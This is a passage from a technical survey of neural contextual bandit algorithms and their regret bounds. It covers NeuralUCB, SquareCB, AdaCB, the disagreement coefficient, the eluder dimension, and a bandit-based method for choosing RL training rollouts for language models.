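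A small λ₀ raises the requirement further, because the width needed to represent the rewards is proportional to (TK/λ₀)⁴. Keeping d̃ near 10 with TK = 40,000 inputs and λ = 1 requires λ₀ to be at most about 0.0027, which makes (TK/λ₀)⁴ at least about 5 · 10²⁸.

Zhou and colleagues write that their width condition is probably not tight. In their synthetic-data experiments, the networks had a width of 20 and 420 weights. With 10,000 rounds and four arms, there were 40,000 inputs, and 420 weights cannot satisfy 40,000 independent linear equations. The first step of the proof therefore fails for these networks, whatever the constants are.

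The weights could also move far from their initial values. With λ = 1 and a width of 10²⁸, the limit on that distance, 2√(t/(mλ)), is 2 · 10⁻¹² after 10,000 rounds. If the same formula applied at a width of 20, the limit would be 45, about seven times the typical length of the initial weight vector. The theory doesn't ensure that the gradients stay close to their initial values when the weights can move that far.

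### The 2020 experiments

The synthetic problems had inputs with 20 dimensions, drawn at random from the unit ball, and three reward functions:

- h₁(x) = 10(x · a)²
- h₂(x) = xᵀAᵀAx
- h₃(x) = cos(3x · a)

Here a is a random vector and A is a random matrix. Each reward included Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The functions can take values outside the range from 0 to 1 that the theorem assumes.

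Zhou and colleagues tested NeuralUCB on real-world data by turning four classification datasets (covertype, magic, statlog and the handwritten digits of MNIST) into bandit problems of 15,000 rounds. Each class was an arm, and the learner lost 1 for choosing a wrong class and nothing for the right one. Every wrong choice therefore had a gap of 1, which the √T theorem does not use.

The seven competitors included LinUCB, a generalized linear method called GLMUCB, and KernelUCB with a standard kernel. BootstrappedNN trains several networks on resampled data and follows a randomly chosen one in each round. Neural ε-greedy uses the same network as NeuralUCB but explores by occasionally choosing a random arm. The other two were NeuralUCB₀ and an ε-greedy method that uses the same fixed gradient features.

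These tests used a simpler version of NeuralUCB than the one in the theorem. Zhou and colleagues replaced the formula for γ with a constant and, on the synthetic problems, tried 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. They tuned the other methods similarly and reported each method's results at its best setting, averaged over ten runs. A learner facing a new problem could not compare complete runs to choose its constant.

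They also retrained the network only every 50 rounds on the synthetic problems, and every 100 rounds from round 2,000 onward on the real datasets. On the real datasets they kept only the diagonal of Z. With the features they used for MNIST, a two-layer network of width 100 has about 784,000 weights, so the full matrix would have more than 600 billion entries. A diagonal matrix treats the uncertainty about each weight separately, even though an observation constrains combinations of weights.

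NeuralUCB had substantially lower regret than the linear methods. LinUCB learned almost none of the nonlinear functions, and GLMUCB learned only some. Neural ε-greedy's regret fell between that of the linear methods and NeuralUCB, which suggests that both the network and the optimistic exploration helped. BootstrappedNN came close to NeuralUCB on some datasets but needed more computation because it trains several networks. KernelUCB did worse than NeuralUCB, although it stopped adding observations after 1,000 rounds to save time.

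NeuralUCB and neural ε-greedy also did better than their counterparts with fixed gradient features. The regret proof cannot explain this advantage because it treats the trained network as almost equivalent to a model with such features. Zhou and colleagues compare the advantage to findings in supervised learning, where the NTK does not capture everything a trained network can do, and leave an analysis beyond the NTK to future work.

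## Neural bandit algorithms after NeuralUCB

Later neural bandit algorithms explore differently from NeuralUCB, and some have regret bounds that don't depend on an effective dimension. The bounds for the main algorithms are still of order √T or larger. In one popular design, the exploration rule itself causes the √T, so a better proof could not remove it.

### Inverse-gap weighting

NeuralUCB needs a confidence width for every arm. SquareCB, which Foster and Rakhlin introduced in 2020, needs only predicted rewards and turns them into probabilities. Let ŷ_b be the highest of the K predictions. The learner plays each other arm a with probability

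pₐ = 1 / (K + γ(ŷ_b − ŷₐ))

and plays arm b the rest of the time. A larger γ means less exploration, as in this example with three arms.

| Arm | Predicted reward | γ = 0 | γ = 50 | γ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 33.3% | 83.2% | 98.8% |
| B | 0.7 | 33.3% | 12.5% | 0.97% |
| C | 0.4 | 33.3% | 4.3% | 0.25% |

If the predictions are right, this exploration adds little regret. An arm with gap g adds g/(K + γg) per round, which is less than 1/γ, so the K arms together add less than K/γ.

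If the predictions are wrong, the learner finds out. Suppose γ is 50 and arm B's expected reward is really 0.9. The regret is then about 0.105 per round, mostly from playing A. But the learner still plays B in an eighth of the rounds, and each time the prediction is off by 0.2. The squared error is therefore 0.2²/8 = 0.005 per round on average, and γ times that is 0.25, more than the regret. In general, the expected regret in a round is at most

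2K/γ + γ · (expected squared error of the prediction for the arm played).

On average, the sum of these squared errors is at most the regression regret R_sq, which is the learner's total squared loss minus that of the best function in its class. This bound holds if the true reward function is in the class, because the noise in the rewards then cancels out of the difference. Over T rounds, the bandit regret is then at most 2KT/γ + γ · R_sq, and the best choice of γ makes this of order √(KT · R_sq).

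The square root remains no matter how good the predictions are. For three arms and 10,000 rounds, √(KT · R_sq) is 1,732 if R_sq is √T, 526 if it is ln T, and 173 if it is 1.

A gap does not help either. With R_sq = ln T, γ should be about 57 for 10,000 rounds. Even if every prediction in the table is exact from the start, the learner loses 0.027 per round to exploration, or 270 in total. Over a million rounds, γ rises to 466 and the total loss to about 4,100. AdaCB, which the next section covers, changes the exploration rule to exploit a gap.

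### NeuSquareCB and NeuFastCB

Deb and colleagues apply SquareCB to a wide neural network and call the result NeuSquareCB. After each round, the learner takes one gradient step on the newest observation. Earlier analyses of wide networks gave a regression regret of order √T, which SquareCB converts into a bandit regret of order √K · T^(3/4). Deb and colleagues state a regression regret of order log T, which gives a bandit regret of order √(KT) up to logarithmic factors, so only the regression regret is logarithmic.

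The logarithmic regression regret comes from the step sizes. If the loss has a single minimum and rises at least quadratically away from it, the learner can use steps proportional to 1/t. Each round then adds a term of order 1/t to the regression regret, and these terms sum to about ln T.

A wide network does not have a single minimum, because many different weights fit an observation equally well. Deb and colleagues therefore add a small random term to the prediction,

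c · Σⱼ εⱼ(θⱼ − θ₀ⱼ) / m^(1/4),

where m is the network's width, θ₀ contains the initial weights and each εⱼ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The term is zero on average, but it raises the expected squared error by c²|θ − θ₀|²/√m. This works like a very weak ridge penalty and leaves only one minimum. A standard proof based on the penalty alone would multiply ln T by √m, so the paper takes the quadratic growth from known results on wide networks instead.

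The theorem assumes a smooth activation function, a width polynomial in T and a nonsingular NTK matrix. It allows an adversary to choose the contexts, and its bound contains neither the effective dimension d̃ nor the norm bound S.

No learner can achieve this under the stated assumptions. Suppose each round brings two new arms whose inputs are at right angles to all earlier ones, and a separate fair coin toss sets each arm's expected reward to 0 or 1. Past rewards give no information about the new arms. The learner's average reward is 1/2 per round, while the better arm's is 3/4, so the expected regret over T rounds is T/4.

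The last step of the regression proof is wrong. A wide network can fit all the outcomes in hindsight with almost no loss, but it doesn't follow that the learner's own total loss is of order log T, because the learner has to predict each outcome before seeing it. If the outcomes are fair coin tosses, the best prediction is 1/2, and the squared errors add up to 2,500 after 10,000 rounds. The √(KT) rate therefore requires a further assumption that limits how complicated the reward function can be. For linear functions of p known features, for example, regression regret of order p · ln(T/p) is possible. This gives a bandit regret of order √(pKT) up to logarithms, but such a bound is useless for a network with more weights than rounds.

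NeuFastCB replaces the squared error with a loss based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence and explores less when the predicted losses are small. Its stated regret bound is of order √(KL⋆) + K up to logarithms, where L⋆ is the total expected loss of the best policy. This would be polylogarithmic if L⋆ stayed constant. However, the regression theorem behind it requires every observed loss to lie between z and 1 − z for some positive z, so L⋆ is at least zT and the bound is again of order √T. The proof also follows the same steps as NeuSquareCB's.

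Deb and colleagues tested both algorithms on six classification datasets, with 20 runs each. Every 500 rounds, they increased the frequency of the class on which the algorithm was doing worst. The four competing neural algorithms, including NeuralUCB, had erratic results, while the two new ones were consistent. NeuFastCB had the lowest regret on every dataset. The tested versions of the new algorithms left out the random perturbation and used ReLU networks with 100 hidden neurons, so they were not the algorithms in the theorems.

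One competitor was EE-Net, which Ban and colleagues introduced in 2022. It trains one network to predict rewards and a second to estimate how much the learner could gain by exploring. Its regret bound is of order √T up to logarithmic factors and does not depend on an effective dimension, but the proof assumes that the contexts are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The learner also has to store every earlier version of its networks and pick one at random for each prediction.

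### Exploring only in the last layer

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration*, proved a regret bound for a method of the NeuralLinear type. Their algorithm, Neural-LinUCB, runs LinUCB with the d outputs of the network's last hidden layer as features. The learner updates the last layer in every round but retrains the hidden layers only at regular intervals. The matrix used to compute the confidence width has one row per feature, rather than one per weight as in NeuralUCB. The learner does not recompute old features after retraining, so this matrix combines features from different versions of the network.

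The analysis assumes that the expected reward is a weighted sum of some unknown features. Apart from logarithms and factors that depend on the network's depth and on d, the regret bound is

d√T + T · m^(−1/6) · E

The first part is the usual linear bound. In the second part, E measures how far the network's predictions are from the true rewards, weighted by the inverse of the NTK matrix.

Xu and colleagues show that the whole bound is of order √T if E stays bounded and the width m is at least T³, which is 10¹² for 10,000 rounds. If all inputs have zero similarity to each other, E² is proportional to the sum of the squared errors over all TK inputs, including arms the learner never plays, so E stays bounded only if the predictions soon become almost perfect.

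A gap could make the first part polylogarithmic, as in the linear model. The second part would still grow linearly in T if the network's width and E are constant. Xu and colleagues used a width of 2,000 in their experiments, which makes m^(−1/6) about 0.28.

In those experiments, Neural-LinUCB had lower regret than LinUCB, NeuralUCB and the earlier NeuralLinear method on three datasets over 15,000 rounds. It was also much faster than NeuralUCB, even though NeuralUCB kept only the diagonal of its matrix. Neural-LinUCB took 783 seconds on the statlog dataset and 3,443 seconds on covertype, while NeuralUCB took 19,028 and 11,941 seconds. Xu and colleagues suggest that the diagonal approximation may partly explain NeuralUCB's higher regret.

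The error term remains even when the algorithm starts from a trained network. *Contextual Bandit Optimization with Pre-Trained Neural Networks* (2025) analyses an algorithm that explores in two phases and then commits to what it has learned. Its regret bound is of order (KT)^(4/5) up to logarithms, plus ε₀√d · KT, where ε₀ measures the error of the pre-trained network. The first term requires K and d to grow slowly enough with T.

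### Random exploration

In *Neural Thompson Sampling* (2020), the learner draws a value for each arm from a normal distribution centred on the network's prediction, with NeuralUCB's width as the standard deviation, and plays the arm with the largest draw. Suppose two arms have predictions of 0.8 and 0.7. The learner plays the second arm about 8 percent of the time if both standard deviations are 0.05, but only about once in 5,000 rounds if they are 0.02. Exploration therefore fades quickly once the uncertainty is small compared with the gap, unlike in SquareCB.

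The proven regret bound is still of order d̃√T, under much the same wide-network assumptions as NeuralUCB's. Deb and colleagues show that this bound, like NeuralUCB's, can grow faster than T.

NeuralGCB, an algorithm by Salgia and colleagues, uses lower as well as upper confidence bounds to avoid the excessive exploration of SupNeuralUCB. In their experiments, it had lower regret than NeuralUCB, neural Thompson sampling and SupNeuralUCB. For ReLU networks, its regret bound is of the same order as SupNeuralUCB's.

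Ensemble sampling replaces the matrix of gradients with several networks, trained on the same data but with different random noise added to the rewards. In each round, the learner picks one network at random and plays the arm with that network's highest prediction. *Provable Anytime Ensemble Sampling Algorithms in Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* proves a regret bound of order d̃^(3/2) · √T, up to logarithmic factors. The extra factor of √d̃ arises because each network keeps its old noise values. Drawing new noise for all past rewards in every round would avoid it, but the number of draws would grow like T² instead of T.

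This paper assumes a fixed set of K arms, so d̃ stays bounded as T grows. But UCB1 already achieves logarithmic regret on K arms with fixed expected rewards. The neural bound can be better only when there are many arms and d̃ is small. The experiments used 50 arms and 10,000 rounds, and with constants and logarithms dropped, the bound is below 10,000 only if d̃ is less than about 21.5. The theorem also requires on the order of K · ln T networks, which is about 460 here. The experiments used ten, and regret was still competitive with less computation.

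### Clicks and comparisons

In *Neural Logistic Bandits*, Bae and Lee (2026) consider rewards that are either a click or no click. They assume that the probability of a click is 1/(1 + e^(−h(x))) and train a network to estimate h. This curve is very flat at both ends. Raising h from 4 to 5 increases the click probability only from 0.982 to 0.993, so a learner needs many observations to tell these values apart. The slope of the curve equals the variance of the reward. Bae and Lee write 1/κ for the smallest slope, so if h ranges from −5 to 5, κ is about 150.

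According to Bae and Lee, the best earlier neural bound, by Verma and colleagues, was of order κd̃√T. Their first algorithm reduces this to d̃√(κT), which is about 12 times smaller for κ = 150. Their second gives each observation a weight equal to its estimated variance. The leading term of its bound is d̃√(T/κ⋆), where 1/κ⋆ is the average slope at the best arms. If the best arm always has a click probability of 0.99, κ⋆ is about 101 and this term is about a tenth of d̃√T. The bound also has a term of order κd̃², which, apart from logarithmic factors, does not grow with T if d̃ stays constant.

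Both bounds treat S as a constant and require a nonsingular NTK matrix and a very wide network. The improvement comes from a new confidence bound that accounts for the variance without depending on the number of weights.

The second algorithm had the lowest regret in experiments of 2,000 rounds with networks of width 20. Bae and Lee set κ to 10 throughout, although it can be as high as 485 million for one of their test functions, h(x) = 20 · cos(x · θ).

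The analysis of neural bandits extends to comparisons, where a person sees two options and says which is better. *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2025) studies this setting but bounds the quality of the final policy instead of the regret. After T comparisons, the policy's loss in its worst context is at most of order √(d̃/T), up to logarithmic factors. This bound excludes losses from options shown during data collection.

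### Choosing training data for Qwen3 models

*Contextual Rollout Bandits for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* uses a neural bandit to train a language model on mathematics problems. The language model writes several solutions, called rollouts, to each problem, and a program checks the answers. A small network called CBS chooses which rollouts to use for training. Its input for each rollout is ten numbers, such as the rollout's reward, its length and how often it has already been used, and from these it estimates how much training on that rollout will improve the language model.

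The paper states a regret bound of order √T · (d̃ + S√d̃), up to logarithms, for the simplified case of one rollout per round and under the usual wide-network assumptions. Regret here compares the chosen rollout with the best one for the language model in its current state, so it ignores how earlier choices affected that state. The actual system selects many rollouts at once. It usually takes those with the highest predictions, but with a probability that falls to a preset minimum, it takes the newest ones instead.

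The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen3 and three training methods. CBS selects either from the new solutions to each problem or from a store that also contains older ones.

| Model | Method | Without CBS | New solutions only | With older solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | GRPO | 28.91 | 31.08 | 30.17 |
| 1.7B | DAPO | 25.92 | 30.00 | 30.00 |
| 1.7B | GSPO | 30.87 | 32.41 | 31.82 |
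| 4B | GRPO | 41.23 | 42.20 | 42.41 |
| 4B | DAPO | 41.33 | 42.77 | 43.93 |
| 4B | GSPO | 44.11 | 44.28 | 43.92 |
| 8B | GRPO | 44.32 | 46.63 | 46.46 |
| 8B | DAPO | 46.41 | 45.63 | 48.06 |
| 8B | GSPO | 48.10 | 48.45 | 49.29 |

CBS improved the average score in 16 of the 18 comparisons. Selecting among new solutions also halved the time spent updating the language model, because each update used fewer rollouts. In a separate test on the 4B model, random selection made all three training methods worse, so using less data does not by itself explain the gains.

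### Where logarithmic rates exist

None of the regret theorems for these algorithms uses a gap. Jia and Wang's ranking algorithm has a gap-dependent bound of order log² T, but for a different kind of regret. No one seems to have proved a comparable gap-dependent bound for ordinary neural contextual bandits yet.

The closest results assume known features. *Leveraging Good Representations in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2021) proves that LinUCB's regret in rounds with a gap of at least ε is at most of order d² ln² T / ε, as in the earlier threshold argument for linear rewards.

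*Double Doubly Robust Thompson Sampling for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits* (2022) proves a regret bound of order d · ln(KT) · ln T when the expected reward is a known function of a weighted sum of features. Instead of a strict gap, it assumes a margin condition, under which the probability that the best arm leads by less than ρ is at most proportional to ρ.

The example with two treatments and a blood test shows why this can be enough. One treatment's advantage over the other was spread evenly between −1 and 1 across patients. If the learner's estimate of the advantage is off by at most w, the learner can choose wrongly only when the true advantage is between −w and w. A fraction w of patients fall in that range, and each mistake adds at most w to the regret, so the expected regret per patient is at most w². If the contexts are varied enough for w² to shrink like d/t for every patient,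 the total regret is of order d · ln T. The earlier argument gave only T^(1/3) because it bounded the sum of the squared widths without using the distribution of the contexts.

A neural version would need the network's error to shrink equally fast at almost every context. If w² is about d̃/t and d̃ grows like a power of T, the total grows at least as fast as d̃.

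## When a gap is enough for logarithmic regret

When rewards are linear in known features, a gap is enough for polylogarithmic regret. *Instance-Dependent Complexity of Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2020) studies which other classes of reward functions have this property. It assumes realizability, a finite number of arms K, and a gap of at least Δ between the best arm and every other arm in every context. The class F of reward functions can otherwise be anything, including a set of neural networks.

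Suppose that F contains |F| functions. Without a gap, the best possible worst-case bound is of order √(KT ln|F|), and Foster and Rakhlin show that inverse-gap weighting achieves it. Only the logarithm of the class size matters, so doubling the number of candidate functions hardly changes the bound. For UCB1, a gap replaces a bound of order √(KT) with one of order K/Δ, if we ignore logarithms of T. The natural guess for a general class is therefore

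K · ln|F| / Δ

This guess is wrong. For some classes, every algorithm has regret of order |F|/Δ.

### Two classes of the same size

Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 types of patient equally often. Treatment A succeeds with probability 0.5 for everyone. Treatment B succeeds with probability 0.4, except possibly for one type of patient, for whom it succeeds with probability 0.6. F contains 1,001 functions, one for each possible exception and one for no exception. The gap is 0.1 in all of them, and the guess gives 2 · ln(1,001) / 0.1, or about 138.

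Now suppose there is no exception. To rule out type 17 as the exception, the learner has to give those patients treatment B, because the results of all other patients would look the same either way. Telling 0.4 from 0.6 takes on the order of 1/Δ² = 100 plays, each adding 0.1 to the regret. The total is about 10 for each type and 10,000 for all of them, which is |F|/Δ.

The learner could skip these tests, but then it would lose 0.1 every time it saw an exceptional patient. Over a billion rounds, each type appears a million times, so missing one exceptional type would add 100,000 to the regret. In a game this long, testing is therefore worthwhile and knowing F hardly helps, since running UCB1 separately for each type gives regret of the same order, up to logarithmic factors. In games shorter than about 100 million rounds, skipping the tests gives lower regret.

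A different class of 1,001 functions is much easier. In this class, the patient types are ordered by their result on a blood test, and B succeeds with probability 0.6 above some threshold and 0.4 below it. If B succeeds with probability 0.6 for type 500, it does so for every type above 500 too, so the learner soon has to explore only near the threshold.

The two classes have the same gap and the same number of functions and arms, but they differ in how much we can learn about other patients from one patient's result.

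### The policy disagreement coefficient

Foster and colleagues measure this difference with a quantity from statistics and active learning. Each reward function leads to a policy, which picks the arm with the highest reward under that function. For a number ε between 0 and 1, consider all policies that differ from the optimal policy in at most a fraction ε of contexts. The disagreement region for ε contains every context in which at least one of these policies differs from the optimal one. The policy disagreement coefficient is

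C(ε₀) = the largest value of P(disagreement region for ε) / ε over all ε ≥ ε₀

In the threshold class, suppose the true threshold lies just above type 400. The policies that are wrong for at most 5 percent of patients have thresholds between 350 and 450. Together they disagree with the optimal policy on 100 types, or 10 percent of patients, so the ratio of 10 percent to 5 percent is 2. The ratio is also at most 2 for smaller values of ε, so the coefficient is 2.

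If B is worse for everyone, each policy that makes an exception in the class with one possible exception is wrong for only 0.1 percent of patients. But every patient belongs to a type that one of these policies gets wrong. The disagreement region for ε = 0.001 therefore contains all patients, and the coefficient is 1,000.

The coefficient is 1 if there is only one context, and it is always at most 1/ε₀. For two arms and linear functions of d features, with contexts drawn from a well-behaved distribution such as a standard normal, it is of order √d · ln(1/ε₀), up to further logarithms. It also grows only polylogarithmically in 1/ε₀ for decision trees of limited depth.

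### AdaCB

Unlike SquareCB, Foster and colleagues' algorithm AdaCB stops exploring in contexts where the data show which arm is best. It works in epochs of doubling length. At the start of each epoch, the learner fits a function to the past rewards by least squares and keeps every other function in F that fits almost as well. An arm is a candidate in a context if it is the best arm there under at least one of these functions. If only one arm is a candidate, the learner plays it. Otherwise, it applies inverse-gap weighting to the candidates alone.

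AdaCB also adjusts the parameter γ. A larger γ means less exploration. One version multiplies the usual γ by q/√q′, apart from a small correction, where q is the share of contexts that still have several candidates and q′ is the share one epoch earlier. If the remaining thresholds lie between 390 and 410, and lay between 380 and 420 an epoch earlier, q is 0.02 and q′ is 0.04. The learner then uses a tenth of the usual γ, so it explores more among the undecided patients. This adds little regret because they are only 2 percent of the total.

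A rough calculation shows why this can give logarithmic regret. If a function picks the wrong arm in some context, it must misestimate the reward of either that arm or the best arm by at least Δ/2. After t rounds, least squares has ruled out functions whose squared errors on the arms played add up to much more than ln|F|. If each candidate arm gets about 1/K of the plays, the remaining functions can pick the wrong arm in at most a fraction ε of contexts, where ε is about K ln|F| / (Δ²t). The learner still explores in at most a fraction C · ε of contexts. If it loses about Δ in reward each time, the regret in round t is about C · K ln|F| / (Δt), and summing 1/t over T rounds gives about ln T.

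The theorem bounds the expected regret of AdaCB, up to constants and powers of ln T, by the smallest value over all ε of

max{ εΔT, C(ε) · K ln|F| / Δ }

The first expression is the regret from using a policy that loses Δ in a fraction ε of contexts. The second is the regret incurred while finding such a policy. The algorithm does not need Δ or C as inputs.

The table gives this bound for ten arms, ln|F| = 20 and a gap of 0.1, again without constants and logarithms of T.

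| Rounds T | C(ε) = 1 | C(ε) = 1/√ε | C(ε) = 1/ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 7,400 | 14,100 |
| 100,000,000 | 2,000 | 34,200 | 141,000 |
| 10,000,000,000 | 2,000 | 159,000 | 1,414,000 |

With a constant coefficient, the bound is K ln|F| / Δ, as in the original guess. With the largest possible coefficient, the bound is √(KT ln|F|), so the gap brings no improvement. For coefficients in between, the bound grows as a power of T with an exponent below 1/2, here T^(1/3). The logarithms matter in practice. For a million rounds, ln T is 13.8, so one extra factor of ln T would raise the 2,000 to 27,600.

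AdaCB can also benefit when the gap is usually, but not always, large. In the earlier example of two treatments whose difference changes gradually with a blood test result, Foster and colleagues' bound grows like T^(1/3) if the coefficient is bounded, as in the threshold argument for linear rewards.

They also prove a matching lower bound. For a wide range of values of K, Δ, ε, C and the class size, there is a class in which every function has gap Δ and every algorithm has regret of at least order

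min{ εΔT, C · K ln|F| / Δ }

on some problem, up to logarithms. The bound for AdaCB therefore cannot be improved without further assumptions. However, Foster and colleagues built these classes specially for the proof, so a large coefficient does not show that a particular class is hard.

In experiments on more than 500 datasets, AdaCB usually did as well as existing algorithms or better, especially on difficult datasets with many arms.

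### The star number

The disagreement coefficient depends on how often each context occurs, which the learner may not know. To get a guarantee for every distribution of contexts, we can use the policy star number instead. This is the largest m for which there are m contexts, each with a policy that differs from the optimal one in that context and agrees with it in the other m − 1.

In the class with one possible exception, the star number is 1,000 when B is worse for everyone. In the threshold class it is 2, counting one patient on each side of the true threshold. Two patients on the same side cannot both count, because any threshold that is wrong for the farther one is also wrong for the nearer one.

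Hanneke and Yang proved in 2015 that the disagreement coefficient never exceeds the star number, whatever the distribution. AdaCB's regret is therefore at most of order

star number · K ln|F| / Δ,

up to logarithms. Foster and colleagues also prove a converse. Take any set of policies with star number S. One can construct reward functions with gap Δ that lead to exactly these policies, such that any algorithm with regret below ΔT/(16S) on every problem has regret of at least order S/Δ on one of them. A bounded star number is thus both necessary and sufficient for logarithmic regret under every distribution of contexts.

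A finite star number is necessary only for the worst reward functions that lead to the given policies. For example, if patients correspond to points on a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest, so linear policies have an unlimited star number. Linear rewards with a gap nevertheless allow polylogarithmic regret. They change gradually, so an algorithm can locate the line from other patients' results, whereas the rewards in the lower bound's construction jump where the best arm changes.

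Foster and colleagues therefore define a second coefficient, the value function disagreement coefficient, which accounts for the size of the differences. Let p be the probability of an input at which at least one function within root-mean-square distance ε of the true function is off by more than Δ. The coefficient is the largest value of p · Δ²/ε² over the relevant values of ε and Δ and all ways of choosing arms.

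For linear functions of d features, it is at most d under every distribution. To see this, write the difference between two functions as v · φ, and let Σ be the average of φφᵀ. The distance condition means that vᵀΣv ≤ ε², and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

(v · φ)² ≤ ε² · φᵀΣ⁻¹φ

So a function can be off by more than Δ only where φᵀΣ⁻¹φ exceeds Δ²/ε². The average of φᵀΣ⁻¹φ is d, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds Δ²/ε² with probability at most dε²/Δ².

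A second version of AdaCB has regret of at most order K ln|F| / Δ times this coefficient, and never more than order √(KT ln|F|), up to logarithms. If we replace the infinite class of linear functions with a fine grid, ln|F| is roughly d. The first bound is then of order Kd²/Δ, which matches the earlier gap-dependent bound for linear rewards apart from the factor K.

### The eluder dimension

AdaCB's guarantees require contexts to arrive at random. Suppose instead that patients in the threshold class arrive in order of their blood-test results, lowest first, and that B is worse for all of them. The learner can never rule out that the threshold is just above the results it has seen, so it has to keep testing B as new types appear. This order makes the threshold class about as hard as the class with a possible exception.

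The eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013, accounts for the order of the inputs, each of which is a context and an arm. An input is a possible surprise at scale ε if some function in F is off by more than ε there, even though its squared errors on all earlier inputs add up to at most ε². The eluder dimension at scale ε is the length of the longest sequence in which every input is a possible surprise at the same scale, which can be ε or larger.

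The star number for reward functions is defined like the eluder dimension, except that the errors on all other inputs must be small, including later ones. It is therefore never larger than the eluder dimension and can be much smaller. In the threshold class, the eluder dimension is 1,000 because a sequence of patients that moves toward the true threshold keeps producing surprises. For linear functions of d features, the eluder dimension is of order d · ln(1/ε).

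Researchers use the eluder dimension to analyse optimistic algorithms for general function classes, including in regret bounds for KL-regularized objectives. The learner keeps every function in the class F whose squared error on past data is within β² of the lowest, where β² is of order ln(|F|/δ). It then plays the arm with the highest reward predicted by any remaining function. As in the UCB1 proof, the regret in a round is at most the confidence width of the arm played.

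If E is the eluder dimension, the k-th largest of these widths is at most of order β√(E/k). Summing the widths over T rounds gives regret of at most order β√(ET). With a gap of Δ, only widths of at least Δ can lead to a wrong choice. The number of such widths is at most of order β²E/Δ², and their sum is at most of order β²E/Δ. Foster and colleagues prove a bound of this form for contexts in any order. They also prove that regret must grow with a somewhat weaker version of the eluder dimension when an adversary chooses the contexts.

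### A single ReLU neuron

For neural networks, the eluder dimension can be enormous. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, consider one ReLU neuron with d inputs,

f(x) = max(θ · x + b, 0),

where the squares of the weights and of the bias b add up to at most R². They prove that both the eluder dimension and the star number are at least (R/(4ε))^(d/2). For 20 inputs, R = 2 and ε = 0.05, this is 10 billion.

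The proof resembles the example with one exceptional patient type. Let the true function be zero everywhere. For a direction u of length 1, the neuron

max(u · x − (1 − ε), 0)

has the value ε at x = u and is zero in all directions that are not very close to u. In 20 dimensions, there is room for 10 billion directions that are far enough apart for each neuron to be zero at all the others. Observations in one direction then reveal nothing about the neurons belonging to the others.

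We can turn this into a bandit problem with two arms. Arm 1 always gives a reward of 0.025, and arm 2 gives the neuron's output, which is 0 in every direction except possibly one, where it is 0.05. The gap is 0.025. Even without noise, trying arm 2 once in every direction takes 250 million rounds. So the gap doesn't help here within any realistic number of rounds, even though the reward model has only 21 parameters.

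Dong, Yang and Ma (2021), in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, independently proved that the eluder dimension is exponential. They also show that when the learner may choose any point in a continuous space as its arm, finding the best one can take a number of trials exponential in d for every algorithm, even if the rewards contain no noise. They therefore compare the learner with a local maximum of the reward function instead of the global one.

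### When the eluder dimension is too pessimistic

A large eluder dimension makes the regret bound for optimistic algorithms large, but other algorithms may do much better. In a noise-free example by Foster and Rakhlin, the first arm always has reward 1/2 and the second has reward 0. For each context, the class also contains a function that gives the second arm reward 1 and the first arm reward 0 in that context. An optimistic learner therefore tries the second arm in every new context, adding 1/2 to its regret each time. With a million contexts that each occur once, its regret is 500,000. The bound for inverse-gap weighting is of order √(KT ln|F|), which is about 5,300 here, ignoring constants.

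An optimistic learner can also explore too little. Foster and Rakhlin describe a problem with 1,024 ordinary arms and ten additional ones, each of which pays either 0 or −1 on average. The average payoffs of these ten arms encode the number of the best ordinary arm in binary. A learner could try each of the ten a few times, identify the best arm and play it from then on, so its regret would not grow with T. The optimistic learner never plays the ten arms because their expected rewards cannot be positive. Its regret is of order √(1,024 · T) in the worst case, or 32,000 after a million rounds.

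Even an optimistic algorithm can have low regret when the eluder dimension is large. *A Unified Model and Dimension for Interactive Estimation* (Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2023) constructs reward functions on a circle that are linear on the half containing the best arm. On the other half, they are zero except at N points, where they can be slightly positive or negative. The eluder dimension is at least N because the values at these points are unrelated. But none of the points can be the best arm, so the learner does not need to know their values.

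Brukhim and colleagues replace the eluder dimension with a measure based on the best arms of the candidate functions. In this example, the measure is at most 16 and gives a regret bound of order √T, up to logarithms, that does not depend on N. But for ReLU neurons with a bias, the new measure can also be exponential in d.

### Learning the neurons first

Xu, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits with ReLU Neural Networks*, avoid both the eluder dimension and the effective dimension. They assume that the expected reward is a sum of k ReLU neurons without biases,

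f(x) = Σ max(θᵢ · x, 0),

and that the learner can choose any x of length 1. Without a bias, each neuron is active on half of the sphere, so arms chosen at random carry information about all of them. In the construction by Li, Foster and colleagues, the bias makes each neuron active only in a tiny region.

OFU-ReLU starts by playing random arms until it has a good estimate of each neuron's weights, up to sign. This estimate determines where each neuron switches on or off, except for arms close to the switching point. With these switching points fixed, the reward is linear in 2kd known features, and the learner runs the linear algorithm OFUL. Half of these features correct for neurons whose estimated sign is wrong.

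The regret is of order kd√T, up to logarithms, plus a term of order at least k¹⁴d⁷ for the random phase. For two neurons and ten inputs, k¹⁴d⁷ is about 160 billion, so the theorem is informative only for extremely long games. The proof also requires every weight vector to have length 1 and no two to be nearly equal or opposite.

In simulations of 1,000 rounds, Xu, Bastani and colleagues used only 20 rounds of random exploration. OFU-ReLU had much lower regret than OFUL alone and three versions of NeuralUCB. The simulated rewards had the form OFU-ReLU assumes, although one version of NeuralUCB also used the correct network structure.

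This problem has no gap, because some arms are arbitrarily close to the best one. If the learner could choose only from arms separated by a gap, the argument for linear rewards would suggest polylogarithmic regret once the switches are known. Xu, Bastani and colleagues do not prove such a bound, and they leave networks with more layers to future work.

### Looking only near the true function

The eluder dimension covers the whole class, including functions the learner can rule out quickly. *Eluder dimension* (Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues, 2026) defines a localized version restricted to small errors. The paper applies it to logistic models, in which the probability of a cost is 1/(1 + e^(−θ · a)) for an arm a of length at most 1 and weights θ of length at most S.

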